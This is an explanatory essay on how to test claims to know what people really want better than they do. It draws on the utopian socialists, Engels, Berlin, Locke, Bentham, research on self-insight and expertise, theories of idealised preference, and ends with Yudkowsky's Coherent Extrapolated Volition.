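# How to test claims to know what people really want

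## Reformers who claimed to know what people really want

People often claim to know what somebody else wants better than that person does. Parents claim it about children, and doctors about patients who refuse treatment. Political reformers have claimed it about whole nations, and economists and designers of AI systems now make similar claims. Here, *claimant* means the person, group or system making the claim. The claimant professes to have *privileged insight*, which is knowledge of people's wants that those people, or rival claimants, lack. We ordinarily find out what someone wants by asking them, but asking is less useful when someone claims privileged insight, because the claimant has already said that the answer may be wrong.

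Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), Charles Fourier (1772–1837) and Robert Owen (1771–1858) all began their work within a few years of 1800. Each believed he had found out what human beings want, but they reached different conclusions, which makes them a good test case. Historians usually group them as utopian socialists, meaning socialists who drew up detailed plans for an ideal society. The label fits loosely, and David Leopold points out in *Marx, Engels, and Some (Non-Foundational) Arguments against Utopian Socialism* that one could easily argue that Saint-Simon, who accepted private property, was not a socialist at all.

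### Three discoveries

Saint-Simon, in *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries* (1803), proposed a public subscription in memory of Isaac Newton. Subscribers would vote for three mathematicians, three physicists, three chemists, three physiologists, three authors, three painters and three musicians, and the twenty-one winners would share the money. He told people without property that they respected the wrong men, such as a mayor who wins some concession over the neighbouring villages, and that they "have not yet noticed" that mankind has only one common interest, the progress of the sciences. He did allow them a want of their own, writing that a physiologist could see that their most constant desire must be for lower taxes or higher wages. He inferred this desire from their needs and did not report having asked them.

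Saint-Simon appealed to a lifetime of observation, to a method of treating social relations as physiological phenomena, to the eventual approval of everyone with whom he had discussed the plan, and to God. Another edition of the same work, *Letters From an Inhabitant*, includes a passage in which he hears a voice at night. The voice decrees a Council of Newton to represent God on earth, and orders people to treat any man who does not subscribe as an animal. Saint-Simon argued that the voice was God's because the religion it revealed was too good for any man to have invented. This is a *self-certifying claim*, one whose only support is the claimant's own conviction or a faculty that only the claimant can check. In the same letters, Saint-Simon wrote that scientists earn their reputation because people verify their predictions. That is a much better standard, but he did not apply it to the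 voice.

Saint-Simon's earlier proposal was a society in which scientists held spiritual power, property owners held temporal power, and everyone voted for the leaders. In *The New Christianity* (1825), he instead derived everything from one divine principle, that men must behave as brothers, and concluded that religion must direct society towards improving the condition of the poorest class as fast as possible. The sciences might well help with this, but they were no longer the goal.

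In *Indices and Methods which led to the Discovery* (1808), Fourier maintained that people everywhere are devoted to wealth and enjoyment, and that the passions behind this never change. In *Of the Role of the Passions*, he counted twelve: five of the senses, four of attachment (friendship, love, ambition and family feeling), and three that moralists had mistaken for vices. The last three were the "cabalist", a love of intrigue and rivalry; the "butterfly", a craving for variety; and the "composite", the enthusiasm people feel when something pleases the senses and the soul together.

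Fourier described his method with some pride as "absolute doubt", which meant doubting everything, including civilisation, and "absolute deviation", which meant avoiding every path that earlier thinkers had taken. He reasoned that God must have intended the passions as a guide to the right social order, since he had given them so much force and reason so little. Fourier called the resulting theory an exact science. He applied it even to children's love of sweets and hatred of dry bread. Moralists wanted adults to correct this taste, but Fourier concluded that God had chosen it well, because jam and fruit would cost less than bread in the coming society.

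That society was the phalanx, an agricultural association of at least 800 people (elsewhere Fourier gave 1,600) who worked in competing groups. Work sessions would last at most two hours, to satisfy the "butterfly", his name for the desire for variety. The phalanx had no place for equality or moderation. Fourier thought it would need no compulsion, because a single successful example would make everyone want to copy it.

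Fourier's respect for people as they are had a limit, though. He predicted that people would come to dislike the family life they now enjoyed. When critics objected that he wanted to change the passions after all, he answered that only tastes would change, while the underlying passions stayed the same. The distinction may be sound, but it allows anyone who claims to know what people really want to dismiss any inconvenient preference as a mere taste.

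Owen managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, and he spoke face to face with the people he claimed to understand. In *An Address to the Inhabitants of New Lanark* (1816), he told his workers that he had felt no anger at their "conduct in opposition to your own good". He thought they had picked up habits of theft, drunkenness and falsehood, along with a belief in the superiority of their own religious opinions, and wrongly imagined that such habits were part of their nature. More generally, he held in *A New View of Society* that those with influence could give any community any character, from the best to the worst, by applying the proper means. On this view, what people want now is mostly evidence of how others trained them. Owen thought the desire for happiness was constant, and the heading of his fourth essay made happiness the end of government. He believed people would find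 it in sobriety, industry and kindness once somebody had taught them how.

Owen had more than twenty years of public results to show, and Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, gave him full credit for them in *Socialism* (1880). Owen's workers worked ten and a half hours a day when his competitors' worked thirteen or fourteen. He paid full wages through a four-month stoppage, and the business still more than doubled in value. These results show that Owen could run a humane and profitable mill town, but not that the 2,500 people in it wanted what he thought they wanted. In the 1816 address he did ask them whether any of his measures had not been meant for their good, but he went straight on to say he was satisfied that they were all convinced. Workers answering their employer also had reasons to be polite. Owen later described them, in words Engels quotes, as "slaves at my mercy".

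His principle led first to a school, which would take children almost as soon as they could walk and offer their elders evening classes, music and dancing. Later it led to communism, in colonies that held property in common.

A mill hand of the period might have wanted better wages, evenings at home with his children, and his own church on Sunday. Saint-Simon would have agreed that he wanted better wages but told him that he had overlooked the sciences. Fourier would have told him that his life lacked intrigue, and that he would detest the household once he had seen his children busy in a phalanx. Owen would have counted his certainty about his church among the causes of his misery.

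Fourier and Owen disagreed about human nature, and not only about which institutions to choose. Fourier thought the passions were fixed, in which case Owen's plan to re-form "the whole man" would repeat the old mistake of the moralists. Owen thought circumstances formed character, which would mean that Fourier had mistaken the results of bad training for permanent human passions. Owen also wanted to stop feeding the "seeds of disunion" among men, while Fourier thought a healthy community needed regular schisms. The quarrel had practical consequences because followers of both men founded communities.

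### Engels's diagnosis

Engels argued that the founders clashed because each took socialism to be the expression of absolute truth, reason and justice. On this view, the truth does not depend on time or place, so its discovery is an accident, and the man of genius who discovered it might as well have appeared five hundred years earlier. But each founder's version of the truth depended on his own understanding, conditions of life, knowledge and training, so the versions could only be "mutually exclusive". Followers who wanted to keep them all had to drop the sharpest disagreements and settle for an average.

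Where the doctrines contradict each other, at most one can be right, but one still might be. A belief also isn't discredited because its holder's circumstances produced it. Owen drew his views about upbringing and environment partly from managing factories, where he could reasonably learn about both. But Engels's diagnosis does rule out accepting a founder's sense of discovery as sufficient evidence, since all three founders had it.

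Engels was also somewhat unfair to the reformers he wrote about. Leopold shows that Fourier had a theory of history, an 80,000-year course of ascent and decline in which the new order could arrive only after centuries of growing abundance. Saint-Simon wrote in a late fragment that the most numerous class was mature enough to need no special supervision.

Engels proposed to replace the founders' visions with a science of history, based on the development of production and the conflict between classes. This was a real change in one respect, because the utopians mostly expected help to reach the workers from above, whereas Marx and Engels held that the workers must free themselves. But Engels still decided what their freedom required when he said that the working class had a "historical mission" to bring about socialism. By his own account, most socialist workers in France and England at the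 time believed in a blended, average socialism, which he dismissed as a "mish-mash". He was therefore claiming to know their interests better than they did, and he based that claim on a theory of history, as Saint-Simon had based his on physiology. Later Marxists would call the workers' failure to see these interests false consciousness. Engels may have been right about the workers, but his claim still needed checking in the same way as the others.

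### Berlin and the "real self"

A mistaken theory of what people want does limited harm if they remain free to ignore it. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, reprinted in 1969, describes how such a theory can be used to justify force. Berlin starts with the innocent idea that to be free is to be one's own master. People know from experience that they can also be slaves to their passions, so it seems natural to divide a person into a rational self that ought to rule and an everyday, impulsive self that needs discipline. The next step is to identify the rational self with something wider than the individual, such as a church, a class or a state, whose will is supposed to be the true will of its members.

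Berlin thought the reasoning was plausible because it draws on a truth. It is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. The coercer claims to know what they need better than they do. At most, this implies that they would not resist if they were rational and as wise as the coercer.

The coercer may then go further and say that people *already* want the thing they resist, because a hidden real self wills it. This differs from saying that they would want it if they understood it better. A patient who would accept an operation if she understood the diagnosis has not accepted it, so a surgeon who operates anyway has overridden her and owes her a justification. A surgeon who believes that her real self has consented will see nothing to justify, and will dismiss her protests as coming from a self that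 doesn't count. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a person would choose, if he were something he is not, as what he does choose.

The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*, a course that reprints the passage, illustrates the milder position with fluoride in drinking water. A government that adds fluoride to protect people's teeth, against their wishes, acts paternalistically. If it also claimed that they had in some deeper sense chosen the fluoride, it would be making the real-self claim.

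The three founders did not all make the real-self claim. Owen's remark about people acting against their own good is plain paternalism, since he never told the drunkards of New Lanark that they secretly wanted to be reformed. Fourier came closer to the real-self claim, because he thought people's passions were already directed at a society they had never heard of, yet he wanted no constraint. So the claim does not have to lead to force, but it removes the ordinary objection for anyone who wants to use force.

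Berlin thought that ideas of self-mastery had historically served oppressors more often than ideas of non-interference had, but he did not think this was inevitable. He named the Führer and the Party Central Committee as users of the language of self-mastery. In later remarks that the Open University course quotes, he called self-government a valid universal goal and agreed that the strong can also abuse the ideal of non-interference, as when tigers and sheep enjoy equal liberty.

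### What "what people want" can mean

None of this shows that the claimants were wrong, and some of what they said about ordinary people is plainly true. People misjudge their own wants out of ignorance, as when they back a measure that defeats their purpose. According to Saint-Simon, revolutionary France paid its office-holders so that men without property could serve, and ended up with so many of them that taxes rose, though the propertyless had always wanted lower taxes. His history may be slanted, but this kind of mistake is familiar. Habit can make an arrangement feel inevitable to someone who has never seen another. Addicts do things they wish they didn't. People also trim their wants to fit what they can get, which philosophers call *adaptive preference*. Berlin himself saw the danger in this. If freedom were only the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects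 by training them to wish for less. So nobody can dismiss in advance a claim to know people's wants better than they do.

Part of the difficulty is that "what people want" has at least four senses. Suppose one of Owen's workers says he wants to give up whisky but buys a bottle every pay day. Given time, good information and no pressure from his employer or friends, he might decide he wants two glasses on a Saturday. Whatever he decided, his doctor would still think that drinking none at all was best for him.

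The man's *stated preference* is what he says he wants. His *revealed preference* is what an observer infers he wants from his purchases. The decision about Saturdays would be his *reflective endorsement*, meaning what he would approve given adequate information, thought and freedom from pressure. Those requirements are the *idealising conditions*, and the result depends heavily on who sets them. The doctor's view concerns what is good for him, whether or not he would ever endorse it, so strictly speaking it is not a claim about what he wants.

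People who make such claims tend to switch between these senses. Saint-Simon's "one interest common to all mankind" sounds like a statement about people's good, but he supported it by citing his acquaintances' approval. Fourier began with what attracts people now and ended with what they would approve after living in a phalanx. Owen talked about his workers' good and promised that the whole world would come to agree with him. This switching matters because evidence for a claim in one sense may be worthless in another. If a man keeps buying whisky, we still know little about what he would endorse on reflection, and even if we could find out, that would not settle whether the doctor is right.

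A claimant therefore has to say which sense they mean and offer an *independent check*, a way to test the claim without relying on their own judgement. The founders' confidence is not such a check, because they were all confident and contradicted one another. A denial from the people concerned does not always refute the claim, because they may be mistaken about themselves.

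## Weighing a claimant's certainty and credentials

The three founders were all certain and could not all be right, but certainty can still count for something. Most people prefer a diagnosis from a doctor who is sure to one from a doctor who is guessing, and a reformer who has studied a town for twenty years also seems to deserve some credit for being sure. How much credit depends on how often people feel equally sure when they are wrong.

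### Locke and Bentham on inner conviction

The classic argument against trusting conviction is about religion. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke attacked "enthusiasm", a person's unsupported belief that God is guiding him directly. Boespflug and Pasnau note in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that Locke added the chapter only in the fourth edition, of 1700. Anstey argues in *Locke, the Quakers and Enthusiasm* that Locke was responding mainly to the Quakers and their doctrine of immediate inspiration.

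The religious enthusiasts whom Locke criticized said that they saw the truth by an inner light, and that asking them to prove it was like asking someone at noon to prove that the sun was shining. Locke replied that, without the metaphor of seeing, this only meant that "they are sure, because they are sure". He then asked whether they saw that a proposition was true or that God had revealed it. A person can see that a proposition in Euclid is true without seeing that God revealed it. He may also not know how an idea came into his head, but that doesn't mean he knows it came from God. If the enthusiast can show by ordinary reasoning that his message is true, he doesn't need the revelation. If he accepts the message only because he thinks God sent it, he needs a reason to think so, and his only reason is the strength of his belief.

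Locke also pointed out that zealots on opposite sides are equally certain. If strong conviction showed that a message came from God, God would be the author of contradictory messages. St Paul was confident he was doing right when he persecuted Christians. So the test has to be something other than conviction, and Locke thought the prophets had accepted this. Moses had seen a bush burn without being consumed, but still did not go to Pharaoh until he had a miracle he could show others.

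Locke's own outside tests were reason and Scripture. Scripture helps less than he supposed, because the quarrelling sects all read the same Bible. A public sign would be a better test, since even a hostile onlooker could see it.

In the same chapter, Locke argues that such people are dangerous to others because we can hardly expect arguments from someone who has not asked for any himself.

Jeremy Bentham made a similar complaint about moral philosophers in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He described a "principle of sympathy and antipathy", by which a man condemns an action merely because he feels disposed to, and treats that feeling as a sufficient reason. Bentham thought this was hardly a principle, because we expect a principle to point to something outside our feelings that can correct them. He claimed that all the various systems of right and wrong could be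 reduced to this principle, and that their different phrases were all ways to get the reader to accept the writer's opinion as its own justification. He expected the practical result to be harsh, since a man who punishes whatever he dislikes can find grounds for punishing any difference of taste.

He also distinguished what causes an action from what justifies it. Dislike may lead someone to oppose a harmful practice, but it is still a bad reason for opposing things, because it often leads to very bad results. Likewise, Owen's conviction about human character may have caused him to shorten the working day, and the shorter day may have been good, but that is no reason to trust the conviction when it leads him to do something else.

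Part of Bentham's complaint also applies to his own standard. He held that the principle of utility, which judges actions by their effect on happiness, needs no other principle to regulate it, and that stating a rival principle is enough to refute it. A reader who does not already accept utility has only Bentham's word for this. Still, other people can investigate whether a measure makes people happier. Claims about what people want should be even easier to investigate, because the claimant could ask or observe the people concerned.

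### How much certainty is worth

A person's certainty supports their claim only to the extent that people who are right are certain more often than people who are wrong. This follows from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, under which a fact supports a claim if the fact is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Locke slightly overstated the point when he wrote that how strongly we believe something is "no evidence at all" that it is right.

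Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people who claim privileged insight are right, and that 95% of those who are right feel certain, compared with 80% of those who are mistaken. Out of 2,000 claimants, 100 are right, and 95 of these are certain. The other 1,900 are wrong, and 1,520 of these are certain. So 95 of the 1,615 certain claimants are right. Learning that a claimant is certain raises the chance that he is right from 5% to about 5.9%.

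The chance that a claimant is right stays low even when they are certain, because so many mistaken claimants are certain too. For certainty to raise that chance from 5% to 50%, it would have to be nineteen times as common among claimants who are right as among those who are mistaken, so at most about 5% of mistaken claimants could be certain. That seems unlikely, because people with serious doubts about their theory of human nature seldom publish it or found a colony on it. Most of the claimants we hear about will therefore be sure of themselves whether or not they are right.

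Certainty can even count against a claimant, because careful observers of other people may know a good deal and still hesitate. If only 60% of those who are right felt certain, and the other numbers stayed the same, a certain claimant would have a 3.8% chance of being right, lower than before we knew he was certain.

If three claimants make mutually exclusive claims, the probabilities of those claims cannot add up to more than 1. Their average is therefore at most one third, and lower if all three might be false. One claim may still be very probable, but only if we have evidence that favours it over the others. If all three claimants are equally certain, their certainty is not such evidence.

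### Why mistaken people feel sure

The 80% figure is invented, but psychologists have found that people easily overrate their insight into others. *You Don't Know Me, But I Know You*, by Emily Pronin and colleagues (2001), reported six studies of the "illusion of asymmetric insight". People tended to think they knew their friends better than their friends knew them. In one study, participants filled in the missing letters of incomplete words. They thought their own answers showed little about themselves, yet they were willing to judge a stranger's character from the stranger's answers. Members of opposed groups also believed that their side understood the other side better than the other side understood them.

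If two friends each think they know the other better than the other knows them, at least one is wrong. The studies show that this feeling of superior insight is common on both sides of a relationship, but they don't show which friend is wrong, or that either is a bad judge of the other. Even between couples, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A reformer's feeling of superior insight is therefore little evidence that the reformer has it.

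Claimants can reply that people are often wrong about themselves, and there is good evidence for this too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position seemed to matter a great deal. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

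Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers who worked from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before would have ended up choosing a pair on the right. They might then have explained their choice honestly without mentioning position.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13% of these trials. Including suspicions that came out later raised the figure to no more than 26%. Those who missed the switch often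 explained a choice they had not made. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

The same group later found choice blindness outside the laboratory. In a supermarket, shoppers who had tasted two jams or smelled two teas noticed no more than a third of the switches. Of 160 people who had filled in a questionnaire about moral issues, 69% accepted at least one of two statements that the experimenters had secretly reversed. But when Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, participants detected 80% of the switches if an interviewer had first guided them through a detailed description of how they had chosen.

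These results give a claimant some grounds for discounting a denial. A mill hand who says he never wanted variety in his work might have just made up a plausible account. However, these experiments mostly concern people's reasons for their choices, and many of those choices mattered little to them. Someone who gives a false reason for preferring a face may still have preferred it. Similarly, a man could be entirely wrong about why he stays in his church and still want to stay.

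The experiments don't favour the claimant either. Nisbett and Wilson found that outside observers tended to explain people's behaviour in such experiments the same way the participants did. They suggested that both groups relied on popular theories about why people do things. A reformer who explains his workers' behaviour may be doing the same. His account of how he reached his insight, whether through twenty years of observation or a rigorous method of doubt, is also a report about his own mind.

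### Alston's defence of circular trust

The best defence of a self-certifying claim is that eyesight has no outside support either. In *Perceiving God* (1991), the American philosopher William Alston asked how we know that our senses are reliable. We might compare what we see with what we touch, ask other people what they see, or check whether a prediction comes true, but each test uses the senses because we have to feel the object, hear the answers or look at the result. Alston called such arguments "epistemically circular" because nobody can accept their premises without already relying on the faculty in question, even though the conclusion isn't one of the premises. He thought the same was true of arguments for the reliability of memory and reasoning. If we trust the senses anyway, he argued, we apply a double standard when we reject religious experience because only religious experience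 can support it.

Alston was defending belief in God, but a claimant could borrow his argument to say that she simply perceives what people want, and that nobody who relies on his own eyes has a right to demand outside proof of her perception. She could also cite Linda Zagzebski. Lackey reports in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that Zagzebski thinks everyone has a natural trust in their own faculties that no non-circular argument can support. Zagzebski adds that I can reasonably believe an authority if I judge conscientiously that the resulting belief is more likely to survive my own careful reflection than one I work out for myself.

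Lackey objects that cults and white supremacists would pass this test. A woman who grew up among white supremacists will use the beliefs they taught her when she reflects, so those beliefs will easily survive. The more closed the community is, the more easily its members' beliefs survive reflection.

One reply to Alston is that people who rely on their senses can predict what others will perceive and correct one another. If I say there is a step in the dark and you put your foot down on level ground, I was wrong. This test is still circular, since you have to feel the floor, but it can reveal contradictions in what people perceive, and it lets others find out when one person's eyes are failing. A man who hears a voice at night, and whose only test is whether it still seems divine, is much less likely to encounter a contradiction.

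Alston knew about this difference but thought it unfair to hold every way of forming beliefs to the tests that suit the senses, since religious experience might not be meant to produce predictions. That answer may be good enough for beliefs about God. It is much less convincing for beliefs about what people want, because wants affect what people say, choose, put up with and regret. Someone who could perceive those wants ought to predict some of these effects correctly.

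Alston also defended only practices that a society had built up over generations and that had their own ways of rejecting mistakes, so a single reformer's private faculty would not qualify. He regarded the conflict between religions as the most serious difficulty for his view, since religious experience offers no agreed way to settle it. Saint-Simon and Fourier also had no agreed way to settle their disagreement.

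### Whether an outsider can recognise an expert

The claimant may have a skill rather than a mysterious faculty. Doctors and engineers know things that most of us cannot check, yet we trust some of them for good reasons. Philosophers have discussed whether the same could be true of moral experts, people who are unusually good at answering moral questions, and much of that discussion also applies to people who claim to know what others really want.

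Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, describes experts as people whose testimony on their subject others ought to trust. Two physicists do not need trust because they can check each other's reasoning, but a layperson has to accept what a physicist tells her without being able to verify it fully. In earlier work, Cholbi called the resulting difficulty for morality the "credentials problem". Only people who do not need a supposed moral expert's advice can judge whether it is correct. The problem would remain even if moral experts existed.

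Sarah McGrath argued in 2008, in a passage that Lackey quotes, that expertise is easiest to recognise when we have an "independent check" that is not itself seriously disputed. Weather forecasters face one every day, because anyone can see whether it rained. McGrath thought that moral expertise has no such check. Philosophers who study moral questions for years still disagree, and so do people admired for their wisdom in different traditions. She concluded that we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves on hotly disputed moral questions.

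Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replied that we can sometimes have good reason to suspect one side more than the other, even when we can't check the answers. McGrath had already admitted this about slavery, where abolitionists could reasonably think that financial interests were distorting their opponents' judgement. Sherman proposed three conditions for claiming this kind of advantage over the other side. Most people with an opinion about it must agree that it is an advantage. Those who lack it would probably have to admit that they lack it if they thought about it. And there must be a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed.

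His first example was dogmatism. People who refuse to consider that they might be wrong will keep their mistakes, and nearly everyone recognises this in an opponent. Dogmatic people may not recognise it in themselves because, for instance, they think it wrong to doubt their faith. He added resistance to new ideas, and ignorance of common errors such as noticing only the evidence that suits one's case. A person who claims such an advantage needs to show that most people who are free of the fault agree with her, even if most people on her own side have it.

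The test for dogmatism is useful for judging claims about what people want. If a claimant can't describe anything that would change his mind, even people who know nothing about his subject have a reason to trust him less. The point about resistance to new ideas is easier to misuse, because any reformer can use it to explain away the people who reject his plan. Sherman acknowledges that history is full of moral fads, and that we should perhaps distrust very new views until they have lasted a few generations. He also relies largely on his own impression of who is dogmatic.

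In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) is more optimistic about experts. A woman deciding how much to give to charity may spend weeks gathering facts, checking herself for bias and talking to people she respects. Even if we don't know the right answer, we can expect her to judge better at the end than at the beginning. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have done more of this preparation than other people, and with better training, so they should be more reliable too.

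The first half of the argument applies well to wants. If a mill hand thinks for a month about whether to leave for a colony, he will probably know better at the end whether he wants to go. The second half applies poorly, because a claimant's preparation makes him more reliable only if it brings him evidence about the people in question. Fourier could have studied the twelve passions for decades without learning what any particular mill hand wanted. The mill hand already has some evidence of what he wants, even if he misreads it.

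### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice, someone who has no opinion on the subject that he feels able to rely on, could choose between two rival experts. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the rivals give, the agreement of other experts, ratings and qualifications, signs of interest or bias, and past record. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Levy agrees that people use all five, but argues that novices can't settle a persistent dispute this way because using the evidence properly takes much of the expertise they lack.

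A novice can't judge most of the premises in an expert's argument, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater knowledge, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. With claims about wants, having an answer to everything may even be a bad sign. Fourier's distinction between tastes and passions, for example, would have given him an answer whatever people preferred.

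The number of people who agree with a claimant is a better guide, but only if they have judged for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are. A follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. His agreement counts only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right.

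In the earlier calculation, one certain claimant raised the chance that the claim was true from 5% to 5.9%. A hundred disciples who merely repeat him would leave it at 5.9%, but ten people who reached the same certainty independently would raise it to about 23%. So a sceptic who went to New Lanark expecting to prove Owen wrong and came away convinced would count for more than a colony of Owen's admirers. Levy warns that outsiders find independence hard to judge in science, where researchers rightly rely on one another. It may be easier to judge when a founder's disciples live in his colony.

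Qualifications depend on the same kind of agreement. As Goldman explains, a profession certifies trainees when they have mastered the methods, and accept the facts, that its established members consider fundamental. If those members have no real expertise, the certificate is weak evidence of expertise. He mentions Robyn Dawes, whose 1994 book argued that the scientific case for much of mental health professionals' expertise was very doubtful, despite their credentials. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues more generally that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices and share their biases. That is hard to believe about eclipses or engine repairs, but easier to believe about people's wants, where experts seldom find out whether they were right. A medical qualification shows that a doctor knows about illness, but not that she knows which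 risks a patient would choose to run.

Evidence of bias is easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The sponsors may have chosen different drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but it would be foolish to ignore the gap. We can likewise ask who gains money, power or followers if people believe a claim about their wants. Levy objects that each side in a dispute usually accuses the other of bias and that a novice can't tell whose bias is worse, which is often true. Also, although bias is a reason to distrust a claimant, one with nothing to gain may still be wrong.

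Goldman thought a claimant's past record might be the novice's best evidence. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether the prediction was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy have good reason to believe that she knows something they don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers.

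Levy replies that if this kind of evidence could settle a dispute, it would usually have done so already. He also notes that success can be ambiguous. New brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Owen's success at New Lanark was ambiguous in the same way.

His first point has less force here than it does in science. Reformers have seldom written down exactly what people would choose or say and then counted how often they were right, so in many cases there is no record to consult yet. A judge could collect one without being an expert on human nature, because the people concerned would supply the answers, but the claimant would have to predict something that other people can eventually observe. Someone who claims only to know what a hidden real self wills has made no such prediction, so they cannot build a record however long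 they repeat the claim.

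## Stating the claim so that it could turn out false

A claimant's record is useful only if we can tell which of his predictions came true, and most claims about what people really want are too vague for that. For example, he might claim that workers really want community, not higher pay. If the workers in a factory then vote for higher pay, he can say that they weren't typical, that the factory never offered them real community, that advertising had confused them, or that their children will see things differently. Some of these replies may be true, but he is choosing among them after seeing the vote.

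To stop himself from doing this, he should settle five things in advance:

1. which people he is talking about;
2. which options they would choose between;
3. the idealising conditions, meaning how much information, time and freedom from pressure they would have;
4. when they would give their verdict;
5. what result would show that he was wrong.

Suppose the claimant means the 400 hourly workers at one warehouse. Their employer can afford a 4% pay rise or, for the same money, permanent teams whose members take a paid meal break together. Each worker gets a sheet showing what the rise would add to their monthly wages, and hears the best case for each option from a colleague who supports it. After a week to think, they vote by secret ballot, and someone who works for neither the company nor the union counts the votes. The claimant predicts that at least 60% will choose the teams, and agrees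 that he is wrong if fewer than half do. A result in between would mean that he picked the more popular option but overestimated its support.

To write the claim out like this, the claimant has to decide how much pay he means. Most people would probably give up a 0.1% rise for pleasant company at lunch, but very few would turn down a doubled wage for it. Whether the slogan is true therefore depends on the size of the rise, and a claimant who understands these workers should be able to say roughly how large a rise they would choose over the company.

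Someone who claims that workers want community may object that a meal break is a poor substitute for it. He should then put a better option on the ballot. If he wants to make a claim about workers in general, he needs results from many workplaces. But if he can't describe any choice that would reveal a preference for community, he hasn't yet said what he thinks workers want.

### What people would want if they knew more

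The idealising conditions cause the most trouble. Philosophers have worked on them mainly to define what is good for a person, but a judge can use them without accepting that definition. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that defining a person's good this way is attractive because it makes her good depend on her own motivations, including those she would have only in better circumstances.

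*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tasted it. In both cases, present wants are a poor guide because the person doesn't know what the option is like. Sobel traces the remedy to John Stuart Mill, who trusted the preferences of people familiar with both options.

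In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure in which a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at times when they bear on the want in question. The person may use whatever the science of the day accepts or public evidence supports, along with the principles of logic. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, loaded language, rewards or punishments. Wants that rest on false beliefs should fade during this process, which Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". He called a want rational if it would survive the process or arise from it, even if other people find it foolish.

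Brandt's ban on prestige and rewards would have excluded Owen's appeal to his own workers in 1816. Brandt's demand for vividness is harder to accept. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who kept vividly in mind what goes on inside other people's bodies might lose the desire to eat with them. That person would have learned nothing false, but we would hardly say they had discovered how little they wanted company.

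In 1986, Peter Railton proposed an adviser, a fully informed version of a person who considers what to want for that person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew everything relevant and considered what he would want if he were back in his actual position, he would want to drink clear fluids instead. Railton used an adviser because people who know more often need different things. Someone who knew every street in a city wouldn't need a map, but he would want his lost self to carry one. After informing the warehouse workers, then, we might ask what they now want themselves and also what they would recommend to a colleague who hadn't heard the arguments.

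Lonnie's adviser also makes a prediction that anyone can check, since Lonnie should soon feel better if he drinks the clear fluids.

### Extrapolating the wishes of humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, and he did not think programmers were wise enough to write its morality themselves. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should then act where people's wishes agree.

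Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so most people would accept that, in a sense, Fred wants box B. In a later example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. This goes well beyond correcting Fred's factual mistakes, because it gives his hopes for himself more weight than his decision.

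Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how firm an extrapolation is. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.

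Anyone making such a claim could usefully say how far they are extrapolating. The prediction about the warehouse is a short-distance claim. Fourier's prediction that people would come to dislike family life was at least a medium-distance one. Yudkowsky thought that humans should rarely go beyond a short distance when they act for each other, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and we shouldn't believe a politician who says he is following Fred's deeper wishes. He accepted exceptions such as parents and children.

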